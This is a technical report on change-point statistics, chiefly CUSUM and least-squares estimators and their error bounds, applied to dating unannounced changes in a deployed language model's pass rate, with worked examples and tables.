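# Dating a sudden change in a deployed AI model's behaviour: change-point estimators and the effect of serial dependence on their error bounds

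## What does it mean to say when a model changed?

Change-point analysis is the branch of statistics that studies series of measurements whose behaviour shifts at some unknown moment. One of its tasks is to estimate, from a finished record, after which measurement the shift came and how far off that estimate might be. This problem now arises with AI models that people use over the internet. Suppose a company runs a support assistant on a large language model, and every hour a script sends the same 100 test prompts to the model's endpoint, the named address at which a provider serves it. About 80% of the answers pass for weeks, but later only about 75% do. Around the time of the drop, on a Tuesday, the company edited the assistant's standing instructions at 9:00 and replaced its document search at 15:00, and the provider may have altered something as well. The company has to find out which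 update caused the drop. Dating the drop to within two hours would rule out one of the company's two edits, but an error of up to a day would leave both as possible causes.

Inspecting the scores by eye is not enough to date the change, because they vary even when the model stays the same. A pass rate computed from 100 independently sampled answers varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of up to 4 percentage points, so a score of 75 sometimes appears before the drop and a score of 80 sometimes appears after it.

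A change in behaviour may come from the provider, which can alter a served model without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list possible reasons: new inference software or hardware, a fix for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions), a quantized version (one that stores its weights in fewer bits and so costs less to run), or a lighter model at busy hours. They also cite xAI's Grok on the platform X, where a modified system prompt reached users three times in 2025. Two of these changes were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Ordinary service monitoring can miss such changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that uptime and latency may look normal while an update to the weights, caching or routing alters what the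 endpoint returns. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), users have no guarantee that a model will stay the same and often get no notice when it changes.

### Testing, raising an alarm, dating

Statisticians distinguish three tasks that people conflate in everyday speech. A test checks a record for evidence that anything changed. An alarm rule runs as the data arrive and stops as soon as the evidence for a change passes a threshold. A location estimator uses a record to estimate when the change happened. This report is about dating the change, and the other two tasks matter only where they affect the date. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, likewise lists testing for a break of unknown timing and estimating its timing as separate innovations.

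A location estimator returns a date even if nothing changed. Aue, Rice and Sönmez (2015) show in *Detecting and dating structural breaks in functional data without dimension reduction* that when a record contains no change, their estimator's position, as a fraction of the record, does not converge to a fixed value as the record grows. Their procedure therefore tests for a change first and estimates its date only if the test detects one.

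The alarm problem is the one that E. S. Page addressed in 1954 with the CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart. Factories already used Shewhart charts, which in their simplest form compare only the latest observation with a limit. Page's decision rule took in the full history of the process, which *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (2024) singles out as the innovation. In the usual modern form, given by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, the chart updates one number with each observation:

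$$W_i = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{i-1} + \ell(X_i)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $\ell(X_i)$ is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after the change to its probability before. Its average is negative before the change and positive after it. The chart raises an alarm when $W_i$ reaches a threshold $b$. For a drop from 80% to 75% with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 4, $\ell(X_i)$ is $0.3125 \times (77.5 - X_i)$, so an hour at 74% adds about 1.1 to the sum and an hour at 81% subtracts about 1.1, but the sum never falls below zero.

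According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Page judged such a scheme by its mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes and its mean time to detection when the change is present from the start. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated record whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the scheme detected the rise 60 observations late, and with a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

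An alarm time is a poor date for the change because it includes the delay. The average delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average of $\ell(X_i)$ after the change. In the pass-rate example, $\ell(X_i)$ averages 0.78 an hour after the change, so a threshold of 6.9, which limits false alarms to about one per 1,000 hours, gives a delay of roughly nine hours. If the 9:00 edit caused the drop, the alarm would typically come that evening, after the document search had also changed. An operator who treated the alarm time as the time of the change might well blame the wrong update.

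The CUSUM location estimator shares little with Page's chart except its name and the use of a running sum. The estimator uses a complete record, has no alarm threshold, and picks the measurement at which the running sum of deviations from the overall mean is furthest from zero. An operator may want an alarm and then a date. In that case, the record ends when it does because the scores looked bad, and a method designed for a record of preset length does not account for this. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) builds a set of candidate dates for this case from the data seen up to the alarm.

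### The single-change model

Most of the theory starts from one equation:

$$X_i = \mu + \delta\,\mathbf{1}\{i > k^*\} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

- $X_i$ is the $i$-th measurement, here the pass rate in hour $i$, and $n$ is the number of measurements.
- $\mu$ is the mean before the change, 80 in the example.
- $\delta$ is the break size, the mean after the change minus the mean before it: −5.
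- $k^*$ is the change point, the last measurement before the behaviour shifts. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{i > k^*\}$ equals 0 up to and including $k^*$ and 1 afterwards.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in measurement $i$, with mean zero.

The relative position of the change is $\theta = k^*/n$. If the 300th of 500 hourly scores is the last unaffected one, $\theta$ is 0.6. A hat marks an estimate, so $\hat{k}$ is the date that a location estimator returns and $\hat{k} - k^*$ is its error. Some conventions differ from this one by one measurement. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues, 2020) labels the first measurement after the shift instead of the last one before it. The change happens between measurements $k^*$ and $k^*+1$, so with hourly scores even an errorless estimate locates it only to within an hour.

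The equation assumes that there is one change, that it is abrupt, that it shifts only the mean, and that the noise behaves the same way before and after it. Pass rates break the last assumption slightly, because the upper limit on their standard deviation rises from 4.0 percentage points at a pass rate of 80% to 4.3 at 75%.

### Some time-series vocabulary

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order. It is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time: any stretch has the same joint distribution as an equally long stretch that starts later. In August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and logged the log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities for possible next tokens). Identical requests should give identical log probabilities, but these fluctuated around a steady average, because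 other requests in the same batch affect the computation and successive requests may run on different processors. This is consistent with a stationary series, though two weeks of data cannot prove stationarity. In the single-change model, the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is stationary, but the scores $X_i$ are stationary only if $\delta$ is zero.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between the noise in one measurement and the noise a given number of steps later. Suppose that busy periods on the provider's servers come at irregular times, last several hours and lower the pass rate slightly. A low score at 10:00 then makes a low score at 11:00 more likely, so the autocorrelation at a gap of one hour is positive. The resulting run of low scores looks much like the start of a real drop. If the autocorrelation fades fast enough as the gap widens, the series is weakly dependent, and averages behave almost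 as they do for independent data, except that the long-run variance replaces the ordinary variance in the formulas.

A stricter condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the measurements does not change their joint distribution. Autocorrelated measurements generally fail this condition, though independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed models, since users adapt to earlier answers and retrieval sources change. Sending fixed prompts in fresh sessions removes the effect of users adapting, but not any dependence caused by shared servers.

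In a functional time series, each observation is a whole curve. Aue and colleagues apply their method to annual temperature curves from Australian measuring stations. In model evaluation, the curve might be each hour's distribution of answer lengths across the 100 prompts. An update that made half the answers much longer and the other half much shorter could visibly change the curve without changing the average length. The equation keeps the same form, but $\mu$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon_i$ become functions and the size of the break becomes a norm, $\|\delta\|$.

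### What an error bound can mean

Theorists often state the accuracy of $\hat{k}$ as a rate. The statement $|\hat{k} - k^*| = O_p(1)$, read "bounded in probability", means that for any probability short of certainty, say 95%, there is some number $M$ such that, however long the record grows, the error stays below $M$ measurements with at least that probability. The notation doesn't specify $M$. According to Verzelen and colleagues, this result goes back to early work on breaks of constant size, and later work refined it to $O_p(1/\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the break in units of the noise's standard deviation. Halving the break quadruples the scale of the error. Both results are for independent noise.

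The rate also shows how much dating a change differs from testing for one. Verzelen and colleagues measure how detectable a change is by its energy, $|\delta|\sqrt{k^*(n-k^*)/n}$, and put the optimal threshold for detection at $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$. A 5-point drop after 300 of 500 hourly scores, with noise of 4 points, has an energy of 13.7 against a threshold of about 1.9. Ten times as much data, with the drop after 3,000 of 5,000 scores, raises the energy to 43, but the error in the estimated date stays on the same scale. A longer record makes it more certain that the pass rate fell, but beyond a point it adds almost nothing about when, because scores from weeks away don't help distinguish a drop at 9:00 from one at 15:00.

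A limiting distribution is more informative than a rate because it describes how the errors are spread as $n$ grows, so it can give the size of the error as a number of measurements. For a break of fixed size, however, the limit depends on the full distribution of the noise, which nobody knows. Aue and colleagues avoid this problem by using an idealisation in which the break size $\delta$ tends to zero slowly enough for the break to remain detectable. The limit then depends on only a few quantities, which an analyst can estimate and use to construct an interval for $k^*$. The interval is approximate, and they note that it tends to be too wide in practice.

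A finite-sample confidence set has its stated coverage at the actual record length $n$, not just in the limit as $n$ grows. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) defines a distribution-free version: a set of dates, computed from the record, that contains the true change point with probability at least $1-\alpha$ (95% when $\alpha = 0.05$) for every distribution that meets the stated assumptions. The set of all possible dates always contains the change point, so a set's length matters as much as its coverage. In *Conformal changepoint localization*, Hore and Ramdas (2026) construct confidence sets whose length, as a share of the record, shrinks to zero under weak conditions as the record grows. Their coverage guarantee requires the measurements before the change to be exchangeable with one another, and likewise those after it. Autocorrelated scores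 generally fail this requirement, and the guarantee then does not hold, even at finite $n$.

All of these bounds give the error as a number of measurements, but an operator needs it in hours. An error of 12 measurements is 12 hours if the script runs hourly and 12 days if it runs daily. Running the script every five minutes would reduce the error to one hour if the noise stayed independent. Scores taken five minutes apart probably share more noise than scores taken an hour apart, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

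### Why two snapshots cannot date a change

At the other extreme, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. With 1,000 questions in each round, sampling noise is a point or two, far too small to explain the 33-point fall.

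Suppose those two results had instead come from a single endpoint that changed without notice between the two rounds. In the model's terms, $n$ is 2 and $k^*$ can only be 1, but knowing this index does not narrow the date. The change could have happened on any day in a gap of about three months, and the expected scores would be the same whichever day it was. Asking 10,000 questions in each round would make the estimate of $\delta$ more precise but would not help date the change. Two scores are also too few to distinguish one abrupt step from several small ones or a slow slide. Chen and colleagues did not face this problem, since OpenAI offered the two versions as separately dated snapshots, but they did conclude that language models need continuous monitoring.

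Telling one candidate date from another requires scores from the time between them. *ChatLog* (2023), a dataset of ChatGPT's responses to benchmark questions, was designed to provide such scores through daily and monthly rounds, in explicit contrast to studies of a few fixed versions. Daily rounds would divide a three-month gap into about ninety possible positions for the change, with scores before and after each to compare. The rounds must already be running when the change happens, because once a provider has replaced a model and withdrawn the old one, nobody outside can score it.

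## How does the CUSUM estimator choose a date?

The CUSUM location estimator compares every measurement with the average of the whole record. If the pass rate fell partway through, most scores before the drop lie above that average and most scores after it lie below. A running total of the differences therefore rises until the drop and sinks afterwards. The estimator finds the turning point in four steps:

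1. Compute the mean $\bar X$ of all $n$ measurements.
2. Subtract it from each measurement.
3. Add up the deviations in time order, which gives $S_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(X_i - \bar X)$ for each $k$.
4. Return the $k$ with the largest $|S_k|$. If several tie, Aue and colleagues take the earliest.

This example uses ten invented daily pass rates: 80, 82, 79, 81, 80, 81, 74, 76, 75, 72. Their mean is 78, so the deviations are 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 3, −4, −2, −3, −6 and the running sums are 2, 6, 7, 10, 12, 15, 11, 9, 6, 0. (The last sum is always zero, which helps check the arithmetic.) The largest absolute value is 15, at the sixth score, so $\hat k = 6$ and the estimated change falls between day 6 and day 7. The first six scores average 80.5 and the last four 74.25, so the estimated break size is −6.25. This probably overstates the drop somewhat, because, as Hinkley (1969) points out in the doctoral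 thesis *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity*, searching for the split with the most significant difference tends to overstate that difference.

### Why the peak marks the change

Suppose there were no noise at all. A share $1-\theta$ of the measurements comes after the change, so the overall mean is $\mu + (1-\theta)\delta$. Each measurement up to $k^*$ deviates from it by $-(1-\theta)\delta$, and each later one by $\theta\delta$. Adding these up gives

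$$|S_k| = \begin{cases} (1-\theta)\,|\delta|\,k, & k \le k^*,\\ \theta\,|\delta|\,(n-k), & k > k^*. \end{cases}$$

The curve rises at a constant rate of $(1-\theta)|\delta|$ to its only peak, of height $n\theta(1-\theta)|\delta|$ at $k^*$, and then falls at a constant rate of $\theta|\delta|$. For 500 hourly scores with a 5-point drop after the 300th, it rises by 2 points an hour to 600 and then falls by 3 points an hour.

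If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the running sum at hour 300 has a standard deviation of about 44. The peak of 600 is far larger, so the estimate is very unlikely to fall in the wrong week. Choosing between neighbouring hours is much harder. The noise-free curve drops by only 3 points from hour 300 to hour 301, so with normal noise the sum rises at this step a little under one time in four. The estimated date can therefore easily be a few hours off even when the drop is obvious.

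The two slopes are equal only if the change comes halfway through the scores. If the same drop came after 25 of the 500 scores, the curve would rise by 4.75 points an hour and then fall by only 0.25. Noise can easily lift a later point on such a flat slope above the peak, so the estimator would tend to date an early change too late.

### Weighted versions and least squares

A little algebra turns the running sum into a comparison of two averages:

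$$S_k = \frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,\bigl(\bar X_{1:k} - \bar X_{k+1:n}\bigr),$$

where $\bar X_{1:k}$ is the mean of the first $k$ measurements and $\bar X_{k+1:n}$ the mean of the rest. In the example, $S_6 = 2.4 \times 6.25 = 15$. So the estimator tries every possible split, takes the difference between the two segment means and multiplies it by a weight that is largest in the middle of the record.

Other weights are possible. Ben Hariz, Wylie and Zhang (2007), in *Optimal Rate of Convergence for Nonparametric Change-Point Estimators for Nonstationary Sequences*, study a family with one tuning parameter, $\gamma$. Applied to means, it picks the $k$ that maximises

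$$D_k = w_k^{\,1-\gamma}\,\bigl|\bar X_{1:k} - \bar X_{k+1:n}\bigr|, \qquad w_k = \frac{k(n-k)}{n^2}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives $|S_k|/n$, which is the plain CUSUM.

Setting $\gamma = 1/2$ gives the least-squares estimator. Least squares fits one mean to the scores before a candidate date and another to the scores after it, adds up the squared residuals, and picks the date with the smallest total, $R_k$. Bai (1993), in *Least Squares Estimation of a Shift in Linear Processes*, starts from the identity

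$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i - \bar X)^2 = R_k + V_k^2, \qquad V_k = \sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}}\,\bigl(\bar X_{k+1:n} - \bar X_{1:k}\bigr).$$

The left side is the same for every $k$, so the split with the smallest $R_k$ also has the largest $|V_k|$, and $|V_k|$ equals $\sqrt{n}\,D_k$ with $\gamma = 1/2$. For the ten scores the left side is 108, and the candidates compare as follows.

| $k$ | Score on day $k$ | Difference of means | $D_k$, $\gamma = 0$ | $D_k$, $\gamma = 1/2$ | Squared residuals $R_k$ |
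|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.22 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 103.6 |
| 2 | 82 | 3.75 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 79 | 3.33 | 0.70 | 1.53 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 4.80 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 50.4 |
| 6 | 81 | 6.25 | 1.50 | 3.06 | 14.3 |
| 7 | 74 | 5.24 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 50.4 |
| 8 | 76 | 5.63 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 57.4 |
| 9 | 75 | 6.67 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 68.0 |

Both weights select day 6, but their curves differ in shape around the peak. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the noise-free curve is equally steep on both sides of $k^*$, wherever the change lies, so least squares avoids the bias of the plain CUSUM, which tends to date an early change too late.

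The same estimator first appeared in the literature as a maximum likelihood estimator. Hinkley (1970), in *Inference about the change-point in a sequence of random variables*, derived the large-sample distribution of the maximum likelihood date, in particular for a normal distribution whose mean changes. The 1969 thesis explains how to construct the estimator. If both means are known, say 80 and 75, the method subtracts their midpoint, 77.5, from each score and chooses the date at which the running sum peaks. If the means are unknown, it estimates them separately for each candidate date and maximises $V_k^2$. Least squares and maximum likelihood therefore give the same date when the noise is normal. Bai's least-squares version does not require the analyst to specify the noise distribution.

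The thesis also compares maximum likelihood with reading the date off the turning point of a cumulative-sum plot like Page's, where the analyst chooses in advance the value to subtract from each observation. The date is biased unless that value is the midpoint of the two means, and both the bias and the variance grow with the value's distance from the midpoint. Hinkley explains geometrically that changing the subtracted value rotates the plot about its origin, which moves the turning point. The plain CUSUM has a mild form of this problem because it subtracts the overall mean, which equals the midpoint only when $\theta = 1/2$.

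### Candidates near the ends

The largest raw difference of means in the table is at day 9, not day 6. The split after day 9 compares the average of nine scores with a single score, 72, the lowest of all. An unweighted estimator would have chosen day 9. In a record of 500 scores with noise of 4 points, the difference of means has a standard deviation of about 4 points at the first candidate date but only 0.36 in the middle. Ben Hariz and colleagues include the weight because segments with few data points give very large statistical errors.

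With $\gamma = 1/2$ the weight exactly cancels this effect, so $D_k$ is equally noisy at every candidate date. With $\gamma = 0$ the weight more than cancels it, so $D_k$ is least noisy near the ends. This makes false dates there less likely, but it also makes a real change near an end harder to find.

Changing one score can make the two estimators disagree. If the last day's pass rate were 62 instead of 72, the plain CUSUM would still return day 6, where the running sum is 21, against 15 at day 9. Least squares would move to day 9, where $D_k$ is 5.0, against 4.3 at day 6. The least-squares date is three days off if the 62 came from a brief outage, but it may be the date the operator most needs if the 62 is the first score from a much worse model. Ten scores are too few to tell which it is, though another day or two of scores would probably be enough. As a precaution, the operator can ignore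 candidates with fewer than, say, 5% of the measurements on either side, but the estimator will then never date a change inside that margin.

Researchers still use both weights. For example, *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) defines its location estimators with both $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, for data where each measurement is a long list of numbers.

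### Changes that leave the mean alone

An update might make a pass rate that used to stay near 80 swing between 70 and 90. The mean would stay the same, so an estimator based on means could not detect the change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Estimation* (Carlstein, 1988) overcomes this limitation for independent observations by comparing whole distributions. Its estimators assume only that the distributions before and after the change differ, and they require no knowledge of either distribution's form. In simulations, they performed well even when the two distributions had the same mean, variance and skewness.

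The calculation resembles the one for means. The estimator replaces each score with 1 if it is at or below a chosen threshold and with 0 otherwise, then compares the share of ones before and after each candidate date. It repeats this for every threshold that occurs in the data and combines the results, for instance by keeping the largest difference. In the ten-score example, none of the first six scores is at or below 76 but all of the last four are, so the shares at day 6 differ by 1, the maximum possible. With a threshold of 72, the shares at day 9 also differ by 1, because the final score is 72 and all the earlier ones are higher. The weight breaks the tie in favour of day 6, since with $\gamma = 1/2$ the weighted difference is 0.49 at day 6 and 0.30 at day 9.

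Dümbgen (1991), in *The Asymptotic Behavior of Some Nonparametric Change-Point Estimators*, placed Carlstein's estimators and earlier ones by Darkhovskh in a common framework that lets the analyst choose among many measures of distance between the two distributions. Dümbgen also sharpened the known results on accuracy and proposed confidence regions for the date, using the Nile data as an example. Ben Hariz and colleagues extended the framework to dependent data, with Dümbgen's estimator as the case $\gamma = 1/2$.

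### When nothing changed

The first six of the ten scores come from before the drop, so a record of those six alone would contain no change. Their mean is 80.5 and their running sums are −0.5, 1, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0. The estimator still returns day 2, with segment means of 81 and 80.25, because it always picks the day whose running sum is largest in absolute value.

These false dates follow a known pattern in long records. For scalar measurements, the theorem that Aue and colleagues prove for this case reduces to

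$$\frac{\hat k}{n} \;\to\; \underset{0\le x\le 1}{\arg\max}\;|B(x)| \quad \text{in distribution},$$

where $B$ is a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero and has covariance $\min(x,x') - xx'$ between positions $x$ and $x'$. Running sums of pure noise look like such a curve once $n$ is large. The theorem allows weakly dependent noise. Dependence changes the height of the curve through the long-run variance, but multiplying a curve by a constant does not move its highest point, so for scalars the limit involves no unknown quantities.

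Ferger (2001), in *Analysis of change-point estimators under the null hypothesis*, derived the density of the estimated date's position in the record when no change has occurred. The density is symmetric about the middle of the record, where it peaks at about 1.48 (a uniform density would be 1 everywhere), and falls to zero at both ends. About 69% of false dates fall in the middle half. A plain CUSUM date's position near the centre of a record is therefore no evidence that the change is real, because noise alone most often puts the date there.

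With $\gamma = 1/2$ the pattern is reversed. For independent measurements without a change, the least-squares date moves toward one end of the record or the other as the record gets longer, with probability one half each. This happens because the largest value near the ends grows like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$, while the largest value elsewhere grows more slowly still. The move is extremely slow, since $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$ is only 1.9 at $n = 500$, so in records of realistic length many false least-squares dates will fall well inside the record. Ferger also covers the case where the analyst looks for changes in one direction only and takes the maximum of the signed sum. The false date is then equally likely to fall anywhere.

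The maximum-CUSUM test, which comes before any dating, uses the height of the same peak:

$$M_n = \frac{1}{\omega\sqrt{n}}\,\max_{1\le k\le n}|S_k|,$$

where $\omega$ is the square root of the long-run variance, or simply $\sigma$ if the measurements are independent. Without a change, $M_n$ behaves in long records like the maximum of $|B|$, which exceeds 1.36 with probability 5%. A larger value is evidence of a change, and the operator can then use the location of the peak as the date. As the record lengthens, a real change of fixed size pushes $M_n$ up in proportion to $\sqrt n$. The 5-point drop in 500 hourly scores gives a noise-free $M_n$ of 6.7. A 1-point drop at the same hour would give 1.34, and whether the test caught it would be close to a coin toss.

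A break in the record can distort the analyst's estimate of the noise. In the ten-score example, the standard deviation around the overall mean is 3.46, which makes $M_n$ 1.37, barely above the 1.36 threshold. Most of that spread comes from the drop. The standard deviation around the two segment means is 1.33, which makes $M_n$ 3.55. The same calculation for the first six scores gives 0.37. Ten scores are far too few for the threshold to be accurate, but the gap between 3.55 and 0.37 is wide.

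The threshold applies only to the plain CUSUM. Dividing by $\sqrt{t(1-t)}$ turns the plain sum into the least-squares one, but Horváth and Rice (2020), in *Limit Results for L^p Functionals of Weighted CUSUM Processes*, note that it also makes the maximum grow without limit even when nothing has changed. A test based on the least-squares sum therefore needs thresholds from a different limit theorem. For correlated data, current versions of the test, such as the one by Kirch, Ranošová and Wendler (2026) in *Fully Functional Weighted Testing for Abrupt and Gradual Location Changes*, use an estimate of the long-run covariance. An operator who instead used $\sigma$ for positively correlated scores would divide by too small a number and find changes that never happened.

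## How accurate is the date when measurements are independent?

For a break of fixed size, the error in the estimated date stays bounded however long the record grows. Many papers state this result for the relative position $\hat\theta = \hat k/n$, which has an error of order $1/n$, while the average of $n$ scores has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. A record 100 times as long makes the average ten times as accurate and the relative position 100 times as accurate. The relative position improves only because the same error in hours is a smaller share of a longer record. Ben Hariz and colleagues note that no estimator can beat the $1/n$ rate, since a record contains only $n$ points.

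Bai shows that, because of this convergence rate, the averages before and after the estimated date have the same limiting distributions as if the analyst had known the true date. In a long record, uncertainty about when the pass rate fell therefore adds almost nothing to the uncertainty about how far it fell.

### Why a longer record does not help

From here on, suppose the script sends 200 prompts an hour instead of 100. At a pass rate of 80%, the variance of one hourly score is $\sigma^2 = 0.8 \times 0.2/200 = 0.0008$, so its standard deviation is 2.8 percentage points. The pass rate still falls to 75% at the break, so $\delta = -0.05$.

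Suppose also that the analyst knows both means, and compare the true date with a candidate $m$ measurements later. The candidate puts $m$ scores from after the change into the earlier segment. This raises the sum of squared residuals by

$$m\delta^2 + 2\delta\sum_{i=k^*+1}^{k^*+m}\varepsilon_i .$$

The first term is how much worse the wrong date fits on average, and it grows in proportion to $m$. The second is noise with standard deviation $2|\delta|\sigma\sqrt m$, which grows more slowly. The wrong date fits better only if the noise outweighs the first term, which happens when the average of the $m$ misplaced scores falls on the wrong side of 77.5%, the midpoint of the two means. With normal noise, the probability of this is $\Phi\bigl(-\sqrt m\,|\delta|/(2\sigma)\bigr)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the 5-point drop, that is 19% for a candidate one hour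 late, 4% for four hours and 0.4% for nine. The probabilities are the same for candidates before the true date.

The expected loss of fit from misplacing the change by $m$ scores equals one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison when $m = 4\sigma^2/\delta^2$, and errors much larger than this are unlikely. The comparison does not depend on the record length $n$, because all the other scores fit equally well under both candidate dates.

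A proof must also rule out all the distant candidates together, since each has a small chance of being chosen. Bai first uses the whole record to show that $\hat k/n$ is close to $\theta$, though this step gives only a rate slower than $1/n$. Bai then uses an inequality due to Hájek and Rényi to bound the probability that the average noise exceeds a given level over some stretch of at least $M$ scores next to the change point. If that level is proportional to $|\delta|$, the probability of an error larger than $M$ is at most a constant times $\sigma^2/(\delta^2 M)$, plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. Choosing $M$ as a large enough multiple of $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ makes this probability as small as desired when $n$ is large.

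### The limit when the break size is fixed

The same comparison gives the full distribution of the error in a long record. It defines a random walk that starts at zero at the true date and extends outwards in both directions. With normal noise, each step is an independent normal variable with mean $-\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and variance $\delta^2/\sigma^2$. The mean is negative because dates farther from the true one fit the data worse on average. The error $\hat k - k^*$ tends in distribution to the position, measured from the true date, at which the walk is highest.

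Hinkley's 1970 result was a limit of this kind, but not in a form that was easy to compute. Fotopoulos, Jandhyala and Khapalova (2010), in *Exact asymptotic distribution of change-point mle for change in the mean*, give computable expressions for normal noise. The estimate is exactly right when neither side of the walk ever rises above zero. A classical identity for random walks turns the probability of this into

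$$P(\hat k = k^*) \;\to\; \exp\Bigl\{-2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac1j\,\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\sqrt j\,|\delta|}{2\sigma}\Bigr)\Bigr\},$$

which is 57% for the 5-point drop.

The limit is a good approximation even for fairly short records. Fotopoulos and colleagues bound how far any probability under the finite-record distribution can differ from its value under the limit. Their bound shrinks geometrically with $m$, the number of scores on the shorter side of the change. For normal noise, the bound is $4\exp\{-\delta^2 m/(8\sigma^2)\}$, which drops below 1% after 16 hourly scores for a 5-point fall and after 96 for a 2-point fall. The bound assumes that the analyst knows the means. Hinkley proved in 1972 that estimating them does not change the limit, though it may take a longer record to get close to it.

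However, the distribution of the walk's steps depends on the distribution of the noise, so skewed or heavy-tailed noise changes the percentages even if $\sigma$ and $\delta$ stay the same.

### The limit when the break shrinks

Small breaks caused a separate difficulty. According to Jiang, Wang and Yu (2016), in *New Distribution Theory for the Estimation of Structural Break Point in Mean*, Hinkley's numerical method is hard to use when $\delta$ is small, because the distribution of the error becomes very spread out. This led Yao (1987), in *Approximating the distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate of the change-point*, to study what happens as $\delta$ tends to zero. For the least-squares estimator the corresponding result, which Bai proved without assuming normal noise, is

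$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\,(\hat k - k^*) \;\to\; \underset{v}{\arg\max}\,\Bigl\{W(v) - \tfrac12|v|\Bigr\} \quad \text{in distribution}.$$

Here $W$ is two-sided Brownian motion, which consists of two independent Brownian paths that start from zero at $v = 0$ and run outwards, one in each direction. The break has to shrink somewhat more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, or it would become undetectable.

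The formula is the earlier comparison in new units. Put $m = v\sigma^2/\delta^2$ and divide the increase in squared residuals by $2\sigma^2$. The cost becomes $v/2$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sqrt v$, as in the limit. As $\delta$ shrinks, each unit of $v$ contains more and more measurements. By the central limit theorem their sum is then nearly normal whatever the distribution of a single score, which is why only $\sigma$ and $\delta$ remain. (For correlated scores, the long-run variance takes the place of $\sigma^2$.)

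Yao also found the distribution function of the limit. For $x > 0$ it is

$$G(x) = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{x}{2\pi}}\,e^{-x/8} - \frac{x+5}{2}\,\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{\sqrt x}{2}\Bigr) + \frac32\,e^{x}\,\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{3\sqrt x}{2}\Bigr),$$

and $G(-x) = 1 - G(x)$. At $x = 11$ the four terms are 1, 0.3345, −0.3890 and 0.0293, which add up to 0.9748. The 97.5% point is therefore very close to 11, and an approximate 95% interval for the change point is

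$$\hat k \pm 11\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Most errors are much smaller than the 95% interval's half-width of $11\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. Half of them are within $1.5\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$, and the mean absolute error is $3\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$. The interval is wide because a minority of errors are large. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the same interquartile range, the half-width would be $4.4\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$.

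### The fall from 80% to 75%

For the 5-point drop, $\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 0.0008/0.0025 = 0.32$, and the half-width is $11 \times 0.32$, or about 3.5 hours. In the opening example, if the estimate is 9:00, when the company edited its assistant's instructions, the interval ends at 12:30 and rules out the new document search at 15:00. An estimate of noon would leave both edits possible. With the original 100 prompts an hour, the half-width doubles to 7 hours, and an interval centred on either edit would include the other.

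The half-width depends on how many answers the script collects per hour, however it groups them. Sending 50 prompts every 15 minutes quadruples the variance of each score but gives four scores an hour, so the half-width is still 3.5 hours. That corresponds to about 700 independent answers on each side of the date. The company would need about 350 prompts an hour to reduce the half-width to two hours.

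A 2-point fall, from 80% to 78%, has $\sigma^2/\delta^2 = 0.0008/0.0004 = 2$. The half-width is then 22 hours, so the interval covers almost two days. The next table compares four drops, all with the same $\sigma^2$. Its last column comes from the fixed-break formula for normal noise.

| Fall in pass rate | $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ | Half-width $11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ | Probability that the estimated hour is exactly right |
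|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.08 | 0.9 hours | 92% |
| 5 points | 0.32 | 3.5 hours | 57% |
| 2 points | 2 | 22 hours | 17% |
| 1 point | 8 | 88 hours | 5% |

The shrinking-break approximation becomes rough in the first row. With a half-width of 0.9 hours, the interval contains only the estimated hour, which is correct 92% of the time rather than 95%. This is partly because the estimated date can only move in whole measurements, while Brownian motion is continuous. The central limit argument also needs many scores inside the interval, and when only one or two determine the date, the exact shape of their noise matters. Bai expects the small-break interval to be too wide, if anything, when the break is large. In the first row, that is true only if the half-width is rounded up to the next whole hour, which is sensible anyway.

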